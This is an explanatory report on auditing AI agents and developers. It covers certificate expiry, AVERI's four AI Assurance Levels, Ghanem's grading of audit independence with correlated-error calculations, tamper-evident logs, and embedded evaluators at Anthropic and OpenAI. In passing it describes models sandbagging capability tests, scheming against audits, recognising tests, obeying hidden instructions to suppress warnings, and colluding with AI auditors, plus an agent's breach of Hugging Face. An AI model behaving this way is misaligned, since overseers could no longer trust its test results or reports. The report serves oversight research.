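A certified stage may no longer fit an agent if its model has changed since the tests. Agent Certified gives operators 90 days to begin a new assessment after a change of model, a new tool or a new data source. The standard assessment takes six weeks, so an agent could keep its tier for more than four months on a model that no assessor has examined. The rule explicitly covers a provider's update if the operator could have stayed on the old version. It is less clear about updates that the operator can't refuse, which may change the agent's behaviour just as much.

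AATCS certificates last a year unless AATCS revokes them. *Governance Scoring* can respond to changes much faster because it recalculates the score whenever an agent's metadata changes. But if a provider updates a model without changing its name, the metadata and the permitted autonomy stay the same.

The Defense Department sets a shorter limit where it has accepted known gaps. Under its purchasing rules, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*, conditional status at the second level stays current for at most 180 days, and only if the contractor's compliance hasn't changed since.

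The refund shop could let only the test results affected by a change expire. A new model could alter when the agent escalates or how it words its approval requests, so the auditor would need to repeat the tests of those behaviors before the agent returned to its old stage. A block in the payment software doesn't depend on the model, so a short check might be enough to confirm that it still works. Until the retests were finished, the agent could run at a lower stage that doesn't depend on the affected capabilities. This would cost less than a full audit after every update, though someone would have to work out which results depend on the model.

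### Comparing cut-offs with later incidents

A cut-off would have better support if agents just above it caused less harm than agents just below it. The published tier and grade tables of Agent Certified and AATCS give no incident rates to support their cut-offs, and neither does the level table in *Governance Scoring*. The Defense Department's rule justifies its deductions by what could happen if a contractor missed a requirement, not by how often those consequences have occurred.

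The MORSECORP case can't show whether contractors with low scores suffer more attacks, even though the company's score was very low. The company paid over a false score and missing controls, and *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that the settlement doesn't indicate any breach.

A proper check would follow many agents after certification, recording how much work each one did and how many harmful incidents it had. It would have to compare agents that do similar work, because companies may give their best-rated agents the riskiest tasks, which would make the high tiers look dangerous. If 2 percent of agents above a cut-off and 4 percent of those below it had a serious incident in a year, a study would need about 1,100 agents in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting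 the difference. AATCS claims 24 certified agents, which is too few for such a study.

The refund shop can check part of its formula sooner, because it handles thousands of refunds. If reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong refunds, they will miss about one for every four they catch. The shop could count the wrong refunds that customers, accountants or the payment provider discover over the next six months. If they find far more than one for every four the reviewers caught, the planted errors were probably too easy, and the shop should lower its estimate of the share its reviewers catch before it gives the agent more freedom.

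## AI Assurance Levels for audits of whole companies

A certified stage shows how freely an agent may act, but not how much the auditor examined or took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* announced a long paper that addresses this gap, written with co-authors at dozens of organisations. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An audit at a high level could still conclude that the company's safeguards are poor.

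AVERI is a non-profit think tank that promotes audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, said that AVERI isn't trying to win audit customers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's funders include AIUC, which could gain from wider auditing.

The proposal covers companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It leaves out companies that only deploy other developers' models, such as the refund shop. An audit would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. The auditor would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards.

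### The four levels

The costs in the table are the authors' loose estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What the audit can detect | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system; some internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in documentation | Achievable now |
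| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the system's internals; samples of logs; staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable test results picked from a larger set | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
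| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of premises | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. They can read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. They also interview key staff but accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The paper acknowledges that some other professions wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit.

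At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, read its records of release decisions and ask staff in several departments how those decisions are made in practice. They also compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to check that the two are the same. These checks could reveal, for example, that a company released a model without the safety review its policy requires.

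At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and they follow major training runs and releases as they happen. Automated monitoring checks for changes in the models' behaviour, and a certificate automatically loses its standing after a material change.

AAL-4 uses methods from arms-control verification. Several audit teams work separately, inspect buildings at short notice and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. The paper suggests that governments might need this level to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety.

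The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They leave open who should have to reach the higher levels and when.

### Why deception requires the upper levels

The distinction between error and fraud comes from financial auditing. An auditor can find many errors by checking a sample of the company's work, but a company that wants to deceive the auditor can influence what goes into the sample.

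AAL-2 assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so an audit at this level can miss a system that the company hides. If a company runs 40 AI systems and one is dangerous, an auditor who picks ten at random from a complete list has a 25 percent chance of including it. If the company leaves that system off the list, the chance is zero, even if the auditor examines all the other 39.

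AAL-3 adds a way to check the list. Auditors account for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes a great deal of it, so a hidden training run should show up as unexplained computing time. The method works less well for actions that use little computing power, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) out of a data centre on a USB stick. The paper recommends rewards for whistleblowers partly for this reason.

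AAL-3 still depends on working monitoring and at least one honest, competent auditor. A company could therefore deceive the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is designed for companies that would try this, so it includes tests of the hardware and attacks on the verification tools.

The model may also mislead the auditor, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous capabilities. The authors expect auditors to investigate this at AAL-2 and above. In January, they thought AI systems were at least a few months away from very sophisticated scheming against audits. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer defer the problem.

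### Abstraction errors

Even when nobody is lying, an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms. The developer of the model behind the shop's refund agent can serve as an example of each.

The auditor may examine only the company's best-controlled system. For example, a developer's public chatbot could be well controlled while the company's engineers use an internal agent with far broader permissions. A favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who took it as a verdict on the whole company.

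Configuration drift makes a correct finding go out of date. After the audit, the developer might relax a filter or send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times. Users could then get different behaviour even though the main model is still the one the auditor tested.

Parts that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. For example, a model might refuse to help with a fraud when asked outright, but carry it out when an agent program breaks the fraud into innocent-looking steps. Conversely, good controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

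The last form concerns security. A developer might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but store its model weights on a poorly guarded internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

They therefore want the lead auditor to study a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. A developer that can't account for its own computing power, for instance, may be hiding something or may not know what its teams are doing. An AAL-1 audit can avoid only a few of these errors, such as mistaking a test of the model for a test of the system around it. An AAL-2 audit also reduces configuration drift, because the auditor checks which model is in use.

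### The same autonomy stage at two assurance levels

The paper doesn't apply its levels to autonomy certificates, but the levels would change what such a certificate means. For example, two vendors might each sell a refund agent certified for stage 4 with the same $100 approval limit, with one certificate based on an AAL-1 audit and the other on an AAL-3 audit.

The first auditor spent three weeks testing a copy of the agent supplied by the vendor. In 300 independent trials, the copy never paid a large refund without approval, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 1 percent. But the auditor didn't check the vendor's claim that customers use the same version with the same settings. If there is a one in ten chance that the claim is false, more trials on the copy can't reduce that chance.

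The second auditor can see the live configuration and gets an alert when it changes. The statistical limit from 300 trials would be no tighter, but it would apply to the agent that the shops actually use. If the vendor changed the approval threshold to $1,000 for some customers, the certificate would lapse until someone reviewed the change.

A deeper audit may also lead to a lower stage, because an auditor who sees more will probably find more faults. A vendor with stage 3 at AAL-3 might have a safer agent than a competitor with stage 4 at AAL-1, yet a buyer who compared only the stages would choose the competitor. Certificates should therefore state both the stage and the assurance level. A scheme could also set a minimum assurance level for each stage, so that no agent runs without approvals based only on a three-week test. This would follow the framework's principle that assurance should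 rise with the harm that a mistaken audit could cause.

The shop's certificate would also depend on the developer of the underlying model. According to the paper, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too.

### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

An AAL-1 audit would probably cost more than a small vendor earns from a refund agent. The paper acknowledges that even some frontier AI start-ups might abandon a product because they couldn't afford an audit. It proposes matching the level to the risk and says automation should lower the price. It also says auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

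Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a company most needs to protect. An auditor with access to model weights is another person who could leak them. The paper suggests vetting auditors, giving them monitored computers and dividing the most sensitive material among several teams. It also recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. It suggests that cryptographic methods could eventually let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during evaluations, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

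The specialised workforce is also small. The paper puts it at probably a few hundred full-time employees, including 21 to 50 at METR. According to the paper, the field could soon cover most developers at the lower levels but not at the upper ones. Accounting firms and security testers could help as subcontractors, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

The paper proposes an accreditation programme to train and vet more auditors. Its basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add specialisms such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks, which would let university researchers gain experience. The paper also proposes carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, who might otherwise turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

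A proposed "auditor of auditors" would check the auditors' work. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would be a non-profit, so that it could pay more than a government agency, but governments would approve its standards. It could repeat an audit with the same access to check the result, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. To limit capture, several governments could appoint board members, and many of the members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

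The PCAOB's record suggests that such a body would help but not solve the problem. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who follow procedures too mechanically and risk missing serious faults, more than two decades after the Enron accounting scandal led to its creation.

### Access and detection

The most serious objection to the levels is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The proposal defines each level mainly by what auditors may see, how long they stay and which methods they use. It lists what each level should detect but gives no measured detection rates. An incompetent team with full access could miss a fault that a good team would find from outside. Financial auditors have long had deep access to company records, yet the proposal itself describes audits as historically weak at detecting deliberate fraud.

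The paper partly accepts the point. It describes the levels as preliminary sketches and calls for research into measures of audit quality that are hard to game, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. It also recommends that independent teams try to fool the monitoring tools and build hidden systems to see whether auditors notice.

Such tests could give each level a detection rate, much as the planted refunds did for the shop's reviewers. A developer could agree to hide 20 known faults, such as a missing safety review or an unlisted model, and tell only a few senior staff. If one team found 16 and another found 13, the difference could be due to chance, but a difference of 16 to 4 would be too large for that. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the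 methods for evaluating them, so the results would also go out of date.

### Audits since January 2026

The only clear case of an assigned level is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, which the paper retrospectively counts among the first AAL-1 audits. No auditor or oversight body appears to have assigned a level to any later audit.

METR has since come closer to an audit of whole companies. Its pilot in February and March 2026 assessed risks from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) across developers' operations. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of analysis and depth of access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for these risks than tests of one model at its public release. METR's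 *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October.

The pilot also depended on the companies' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that participants had a "silent exit option" and that METR challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, though it stands by the claims it published. Because companies could leave quietly, readers can't be sure that those that remained are typical of the industry.

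The forecast that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 was at best partly right. The METR pilot is good evidence that outsiders could assess whole companies by then, with deeper access than before. But the proposal calls for accredited auditors at AAL-2, and in September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) was still calling for an accreditation body. Ordinary practice had also changed little. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the same month, reports that outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

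The forecast was conditional on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect company secrets, so a delay doesn't show that AAL-2 is unworkable. The delay does make early 2027 look optimistic for AAL-3, which would require continuous monitoring and auditors paid by someone other than the audited company.

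## Grading the independence of the audit itself

An auditor with full access to a company's records can still miss a fault if the auditor's software has the same blind spot as the audited agent, or if somebody altered the records first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit on these weaknesses. It gives the audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, for principal (P), substrate (S) and evidence (E), whereas the professional codes for auditors treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money.

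| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what technology auditor and auditee share | E: who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Some parts differ, but both use the same tools | The operator or provider that controls the logs |
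| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different vendors and tools | A provider that invents records before they enter a tamper-evident log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | Several vendors' models, plus a fixed-rule program for the most important checks | Only someone who breaks the security hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three axes. Ghanem suggests a minimum of 1 on every axis for low-risk systems and 2 for high-risk ones. Safety-critical systems would need 3 for P, 2 for S and 3 for E.

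Suppose the refund shop hires an outside firm, which gets a 2 for P. The firm uses an AI model to write test requests and judge the agent's replies. If the firm uses the same model and surrounding setup as the agent, S is 0, and so is the audit's grade. If the agent's vendor won't disclose which model it uses, S can be at most 1.

E is the lowest grade among the records the auditor's opinion depends on, so one well-protected record can't make up for a weak one. The requirements for securing a record are strict, but who holds it counts for little. For example, the payment provider has little reason to help the shop hide a wrong refund, but its records would get at most a 1 unless the provider signed them and an outsider witnessed them.

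The same grades apply when an AI agent audits people's work. An agent that checks invoices drafted by its own model family gets a 0 for S. Whatever the grades, a named person must issue the audit opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

### Why auditors built on the same model add little

Imagine that the refund agent overlooks 10 percent of fraudulent requests and that an AI auditor also misses 10 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent. If the auditor misses exactly the requests that the agent misses, both miss 10 percent and the auditor adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is

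*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.44, both miss about 5 percent, so the auditor catches only half of what the agent overlooked.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Score each auditor 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. One auditor's score has a variance of *v* = *p*(1 − *p*).
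2. The average score of *n* independent auditors has a variance of *v*/*n*, because their individual errors partly cancel out.
3. If every pair of auditors has correlation *ρ*, fewer errors cancel out, and the variance is (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).
4. The effective number of auditors is the number of independent auditors whose average would have the same variance. Setting *v*/*n*ₑ equal to the expression in step 3 gives

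*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *ρ* for nine language models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

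The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

A different vendor doesn't guarantee different errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel had only two same-developer pairs, too few to measure precisely how much changing vendors helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, found that models from the same company agree more often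 when both are wrong. It also found more agreement between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend. If the trend continues, a 2 for S could become worth less.

Programs written by models also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of five programs from one model achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from several models achieved 44 percent. Ghanem cites a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately by human programmers, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

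### What a second reviewer finds

The effective number describes how much an average improves, but an audit doesn't have to average its reviewers, since one who finds a fault may be enough. Song (2026) tested something closer to this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, according to the experiment's logs. A new session of the same model found 56 errors. A second review by that model raised the total to 64, while one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85.

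GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the material where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, did no better than the model that had written the material. Song also used a program to count matches and didn't check its accuracy by hand.

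This is a problem for the S grade, which does not measure skill. An auditor could raise S from 0 to 2 by switching to a weaker model from another vendor, and then find fewer faults. Testing both models on planted errors first would show whether the switch would help.

In the original version, Ghanem made the stronger claim that no number of same-model auditors could push the share of missed faults below a certain floor, because some faults, such as a hidden instruction that works on a whole model family, get past every auditor built on that family. If each auditor misses 10 percent of faults and 90 percent of those misses come from shared technology, the floor is 9 percent.

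The revised version is more cautious, after a replication by Taiko Toeda of the Tokyo company MOBIUS, who pointed out that correlations between pairs of auditors can't show whether there is a floor or how high it is. Ghanem shows this with nine auditors that are correlated like Kohli's judges and each miss 10 percent of faults. If shared faults explain the correlation, all nine miss the same 4.6 percent of faults. If some faults are merely harder than others, all nine miss only 0.9 percent. Both explanations predict the same result for two auditors, so only tests with three or more can tell them apart.

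### Tamper-evident and attested records

Even an independent auditor can't find a wrong refund if someone has deleted it from the log. The company that holds an ordinary log may be a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of AWS CloudTrail, a logging service whose customers can check that their logs are intact but must trust Amazon as the operator.

A tamper-evident log reduces the need for that trust. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each record and combines them into a single fingerprint, which an outside witness copies and keeps. If the shop's vendor later changes a $500 refund to $50, the combined fingerprint no longer matches the witness's copy, but this check can't detect a refund that the vendor falsely recorded as $50 in the first place. A tamper-evident log with signed records of the agent's actions earns a 2 for E.

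To get a 3, the agent has to run in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a statement of which code the enclave has loaded. An auditor can compare the statement with the approved version of the agent and check that the records came from that code.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety tests in a secure hardware enclave, so that neither the model's owner nor the auditor has to reveal its secrets to the other. Processing 100,000 tokens (small pieces of text) with a small Llama model cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype used slower general-purpose processors, and the team expects that graphics processors with enclaves could narrow the gap to about five times. Everyone involved still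 has to trust the hardware's maker.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot that used such graphics processors on a commercial model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. But the enclaves were on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on infrastructure from the company whose model they were testing.

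The pilot shows that attested tests of a commercial model are feasible. An audit of the refund agent would need more, because it would cover records from months of live payments. Ghanem's protocol would sign each of the agent's actions inside an enclave and add it to a witnessed log. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the underlying hardware is ready for production, but that the software for deeper evaluations still has to be built and tested.

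### An audit of a procurement agent

Ghanem works through an imaginary agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. Four kinds of fault can occur:

- **Hidden instruction:** a supplier's note contains text that makes the agent suppress a warning.
- **Duplicate invoice:** a supplier's bill arrives twice, the second time with different payment details.
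- **Rewritten log:** an operator removes a warning from the records afterwards.
- **Collusion:** the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

If the agent reports on itself, all three grades are 0. It may catch a duplicate invoice on its own, but nothing connects its report to what happened.

In a more typical arrangement, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks on the provider's logs. P is 1, S is 0 and E is 1, so the overall grade is still 0. The hidden instruction would tend to fool both agents, and an operator could still rewrite the logs.

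In the last case, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program that matches the documents, and the records are attested. P is 2, S is 3 and E is 3, so the grade is 2. The program finds duplicates reliably, and a rewritten log no longer matches its fingerprint. Collusion is harder because the two agents have different vendors and tools.

Ghanem then quantifies these arguments with a mathematical model. The table gives the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the procurement agent missed. Some entries for rewritten logs follow from the model's rules.

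| Audit | P, S, E | Grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator-appointed, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| High-risk minimum | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |
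| External, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

Ghanem calculated these percentages from chosen inputs rather than measuring them. The 5.9 percent, for example, comes from three assumptions: each agent misses 10 percent of faults, 90 percent of a same-family auditor's misses come from shared technology, and an internal team reports 60 percent of what its agent catches. The first two mean that the second agent catches 9.9 percent of the faults that the first one missed, and 60 percent of 9.9 is 5.9. Ghanem also assumes that an external firm reports 90 percent of what it catches and that an auditor appointed by a regulator reports everything.

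The calculation leaves out anything the internal team finds on its own, because people in the model only pass on what the second agent finds. A competent team that also checks invoices itself would probably find far more than 5.9 percent. The zeros also depend on the assumption that rewritten logs and collusion leave no usable trace unless the records are tamper-evident. In a real company, an operator might delete a warning and forget that the bank statement still shows the payment.

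### The weakest link in 64 combinations

Ghanem uses the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved good verdict needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent misses, and altered records can support any version of events. So even an audit by a regulator's appointee gets a 0 if it runs the auditee's model on the agent's own account of events.

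Three grades with four possible values each allow 64 combinations. After putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, Ghanem compared several scoring rules for each combination with the model's result for the fault that the audit is least likely to catch. A rule overstates an audit when its score is higher than the model's result.

| Rule | Overstates | Understates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
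| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the three grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Full marks for 3, 3, 3 and zero for anything else | 0% | 35.9% |

The mean does badly because strong grades can hide a fatal weakness, much as averaging hid the refund shop's inability to recover money. An auditor with 3 for P, 3 for S and 0 for E has a mean of 2 out of 3, but in the model that auditor never catches someone who rewrites the log.

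The product overstates less often than the lowest grade, and a rule that fails almost everyone never overstates. Ghanem concedes that the lowest grade isn't the best predictor either. Its rank correlation with the worst-case result is 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the mean and 0.71 for the product. Ghanem keeps the lowest grade because of the weakest-link argument, because it understates less than the other cautious rules, and because it is easy to understand.

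In a recalculation of the 64 cases, the lowest grade overstates 17 combinations, nine of which have a 1 for E. The protocol gives ordinary logs a point for E, although in the model they are worthless against rewriting and collusion. If a 1 for E counted as zero, the lowest grade would overstate only eight combinations and the product only one. The choice of rule therefore matters less here than where the protocol sets the threshold for acceptable evidence.

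### How the results depend on the assumptions

Ghanem varied the inputs to test which conclusions held. The internal audit's 5.9 percent ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent, depending on how many misses come from shared technology and how much the internal team reports. The external audit's worst case falls from 77.3 to 45.8 percent if using several vendors' models adds no benefit beyond that of the fixed-rule program. The external audit's figure stays well above the internal one's throughout, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

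The advantage of the lowest grade over the mean is less robust, because it depends on the main model's assumption that an agent's review of itself contributes nothing. If agents reviewing themselves report 20 percent of what they catch, the mean ranks audits better than the lowest grade does, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.58.

A higher grade doesn't always mean a better audit, even within the model. An internal team with different technology and attested records gets a 1 but has a worst case of 51.6 percent, while an external audit that barely meets the high-risk minimum gets a 2 and has a worst case of 45.8 percent. A regulator that followed the suggested minimum would accept the external audit and reject the internal one. But this reversal depends on the same assumption about several vendors' models. Without the extra benefit, the internal team's worst case drops to 30.6 percent,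 below the external audit's.

Such reversals are uncommon. Among 1,158 pairs of combinations with different grades, the combination with the higher grade had a better worst case in 70.5 percent of pairs, the same worst case in 24.2 percent and a worse one in 5.4 percent. Worst cases within grade 1 alone range from 0 to 51.6 percent, so the protocol requires auditors to publish all three grades. Ghanem now describes the suggested minimums as placeholders.

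The results also depend on the choice of the four faults. None of them requires a 3 for E, so attested records never score better than tamper-evident ones. If a provider might invent records before they enter the log, every audit with an E below 3 would have a worst case of zero, including one that meets the high-risk minimum, and only 12 of the 64 combinations would have any chance of catching every fault.

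The model includes no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect. The protocol does call for auditors to report their false-alarm rate if someone has measured it.

No one has yet tested whether the grades predict what real audits find. Ghanem proposes planting faults in test agents and having auditors with different S grades look for them. The only outside user of the grades so far is Certisyn, a verification company that gave its own published records a 2 for P and a 2 for E. Ghanem points out that a company's grade for itself is only a claim, and cautions readers that the protocol's author has an interest in the assurance market.

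### Genuine records that cover too little

An audit could get a 3 on every axis and still examine the wrong things, which Ghanem calls "well-attested irrelevance". Attestation proves which code ran, not that the code is correct. Ghanem mentions a safety filter that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An attestation of the software package would not have revealed this, so the auditor also needs to record which rules were active while the agent ran.

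Genuine records can also be incomplete. Suppose the refund agent made 6,000 payments last month, but the auditor's software reads at most 1,000 records at a time and nobody notices the limit. Every record it reads has a valid signature and fingerprint, so E could still be 3, even though the auditor has seen only a sixth of the payments. If the software always starts with the oldest records, it will miss any fault that began in the last week.

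The agent might also pay some refunds through a web page that the log doesn't cover, and the fingerprints would still all match. As in the log test, comparing the number and total value of the refunds the auditor examined with the payment provider's records would reveal both gaps.

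## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. An auditor who depends on the records a company hands over may never learn which ones are missing, but an embedded evaluator has a better chance because they can ask an engineer where the rest of the data is. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators in the second half of 2026, on different terms.

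### From testing models to working inside the company

OpenAI has supported outside tests of its unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined areas such as deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external tests shortly before release are not enough. Apollo, a safety lab that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some of the most severe risks may arise then. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. The problem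 arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. To let outsiders verify a slowdown, he proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

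In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

### The terms compared

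The table covers two arrangements at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the terms for METR's embedded team, and a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, covers them in more detail. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staffed its assessment of Anthropic's research, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms.

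| | METR's research assessment at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | August 12 to October 29 | Under way by October 15 | Four months, announced November 16 |
| Staff | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people | Six people | Six people |
| Access | About 15 interviews; data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; conversations with researchers |
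| Payment and supplies | No payment; free use of Anthropic's models | Laptops and office space from Anthropic | Tools and computing power from OpenAI |
| Who publishes | METR | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, in two reports |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
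| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

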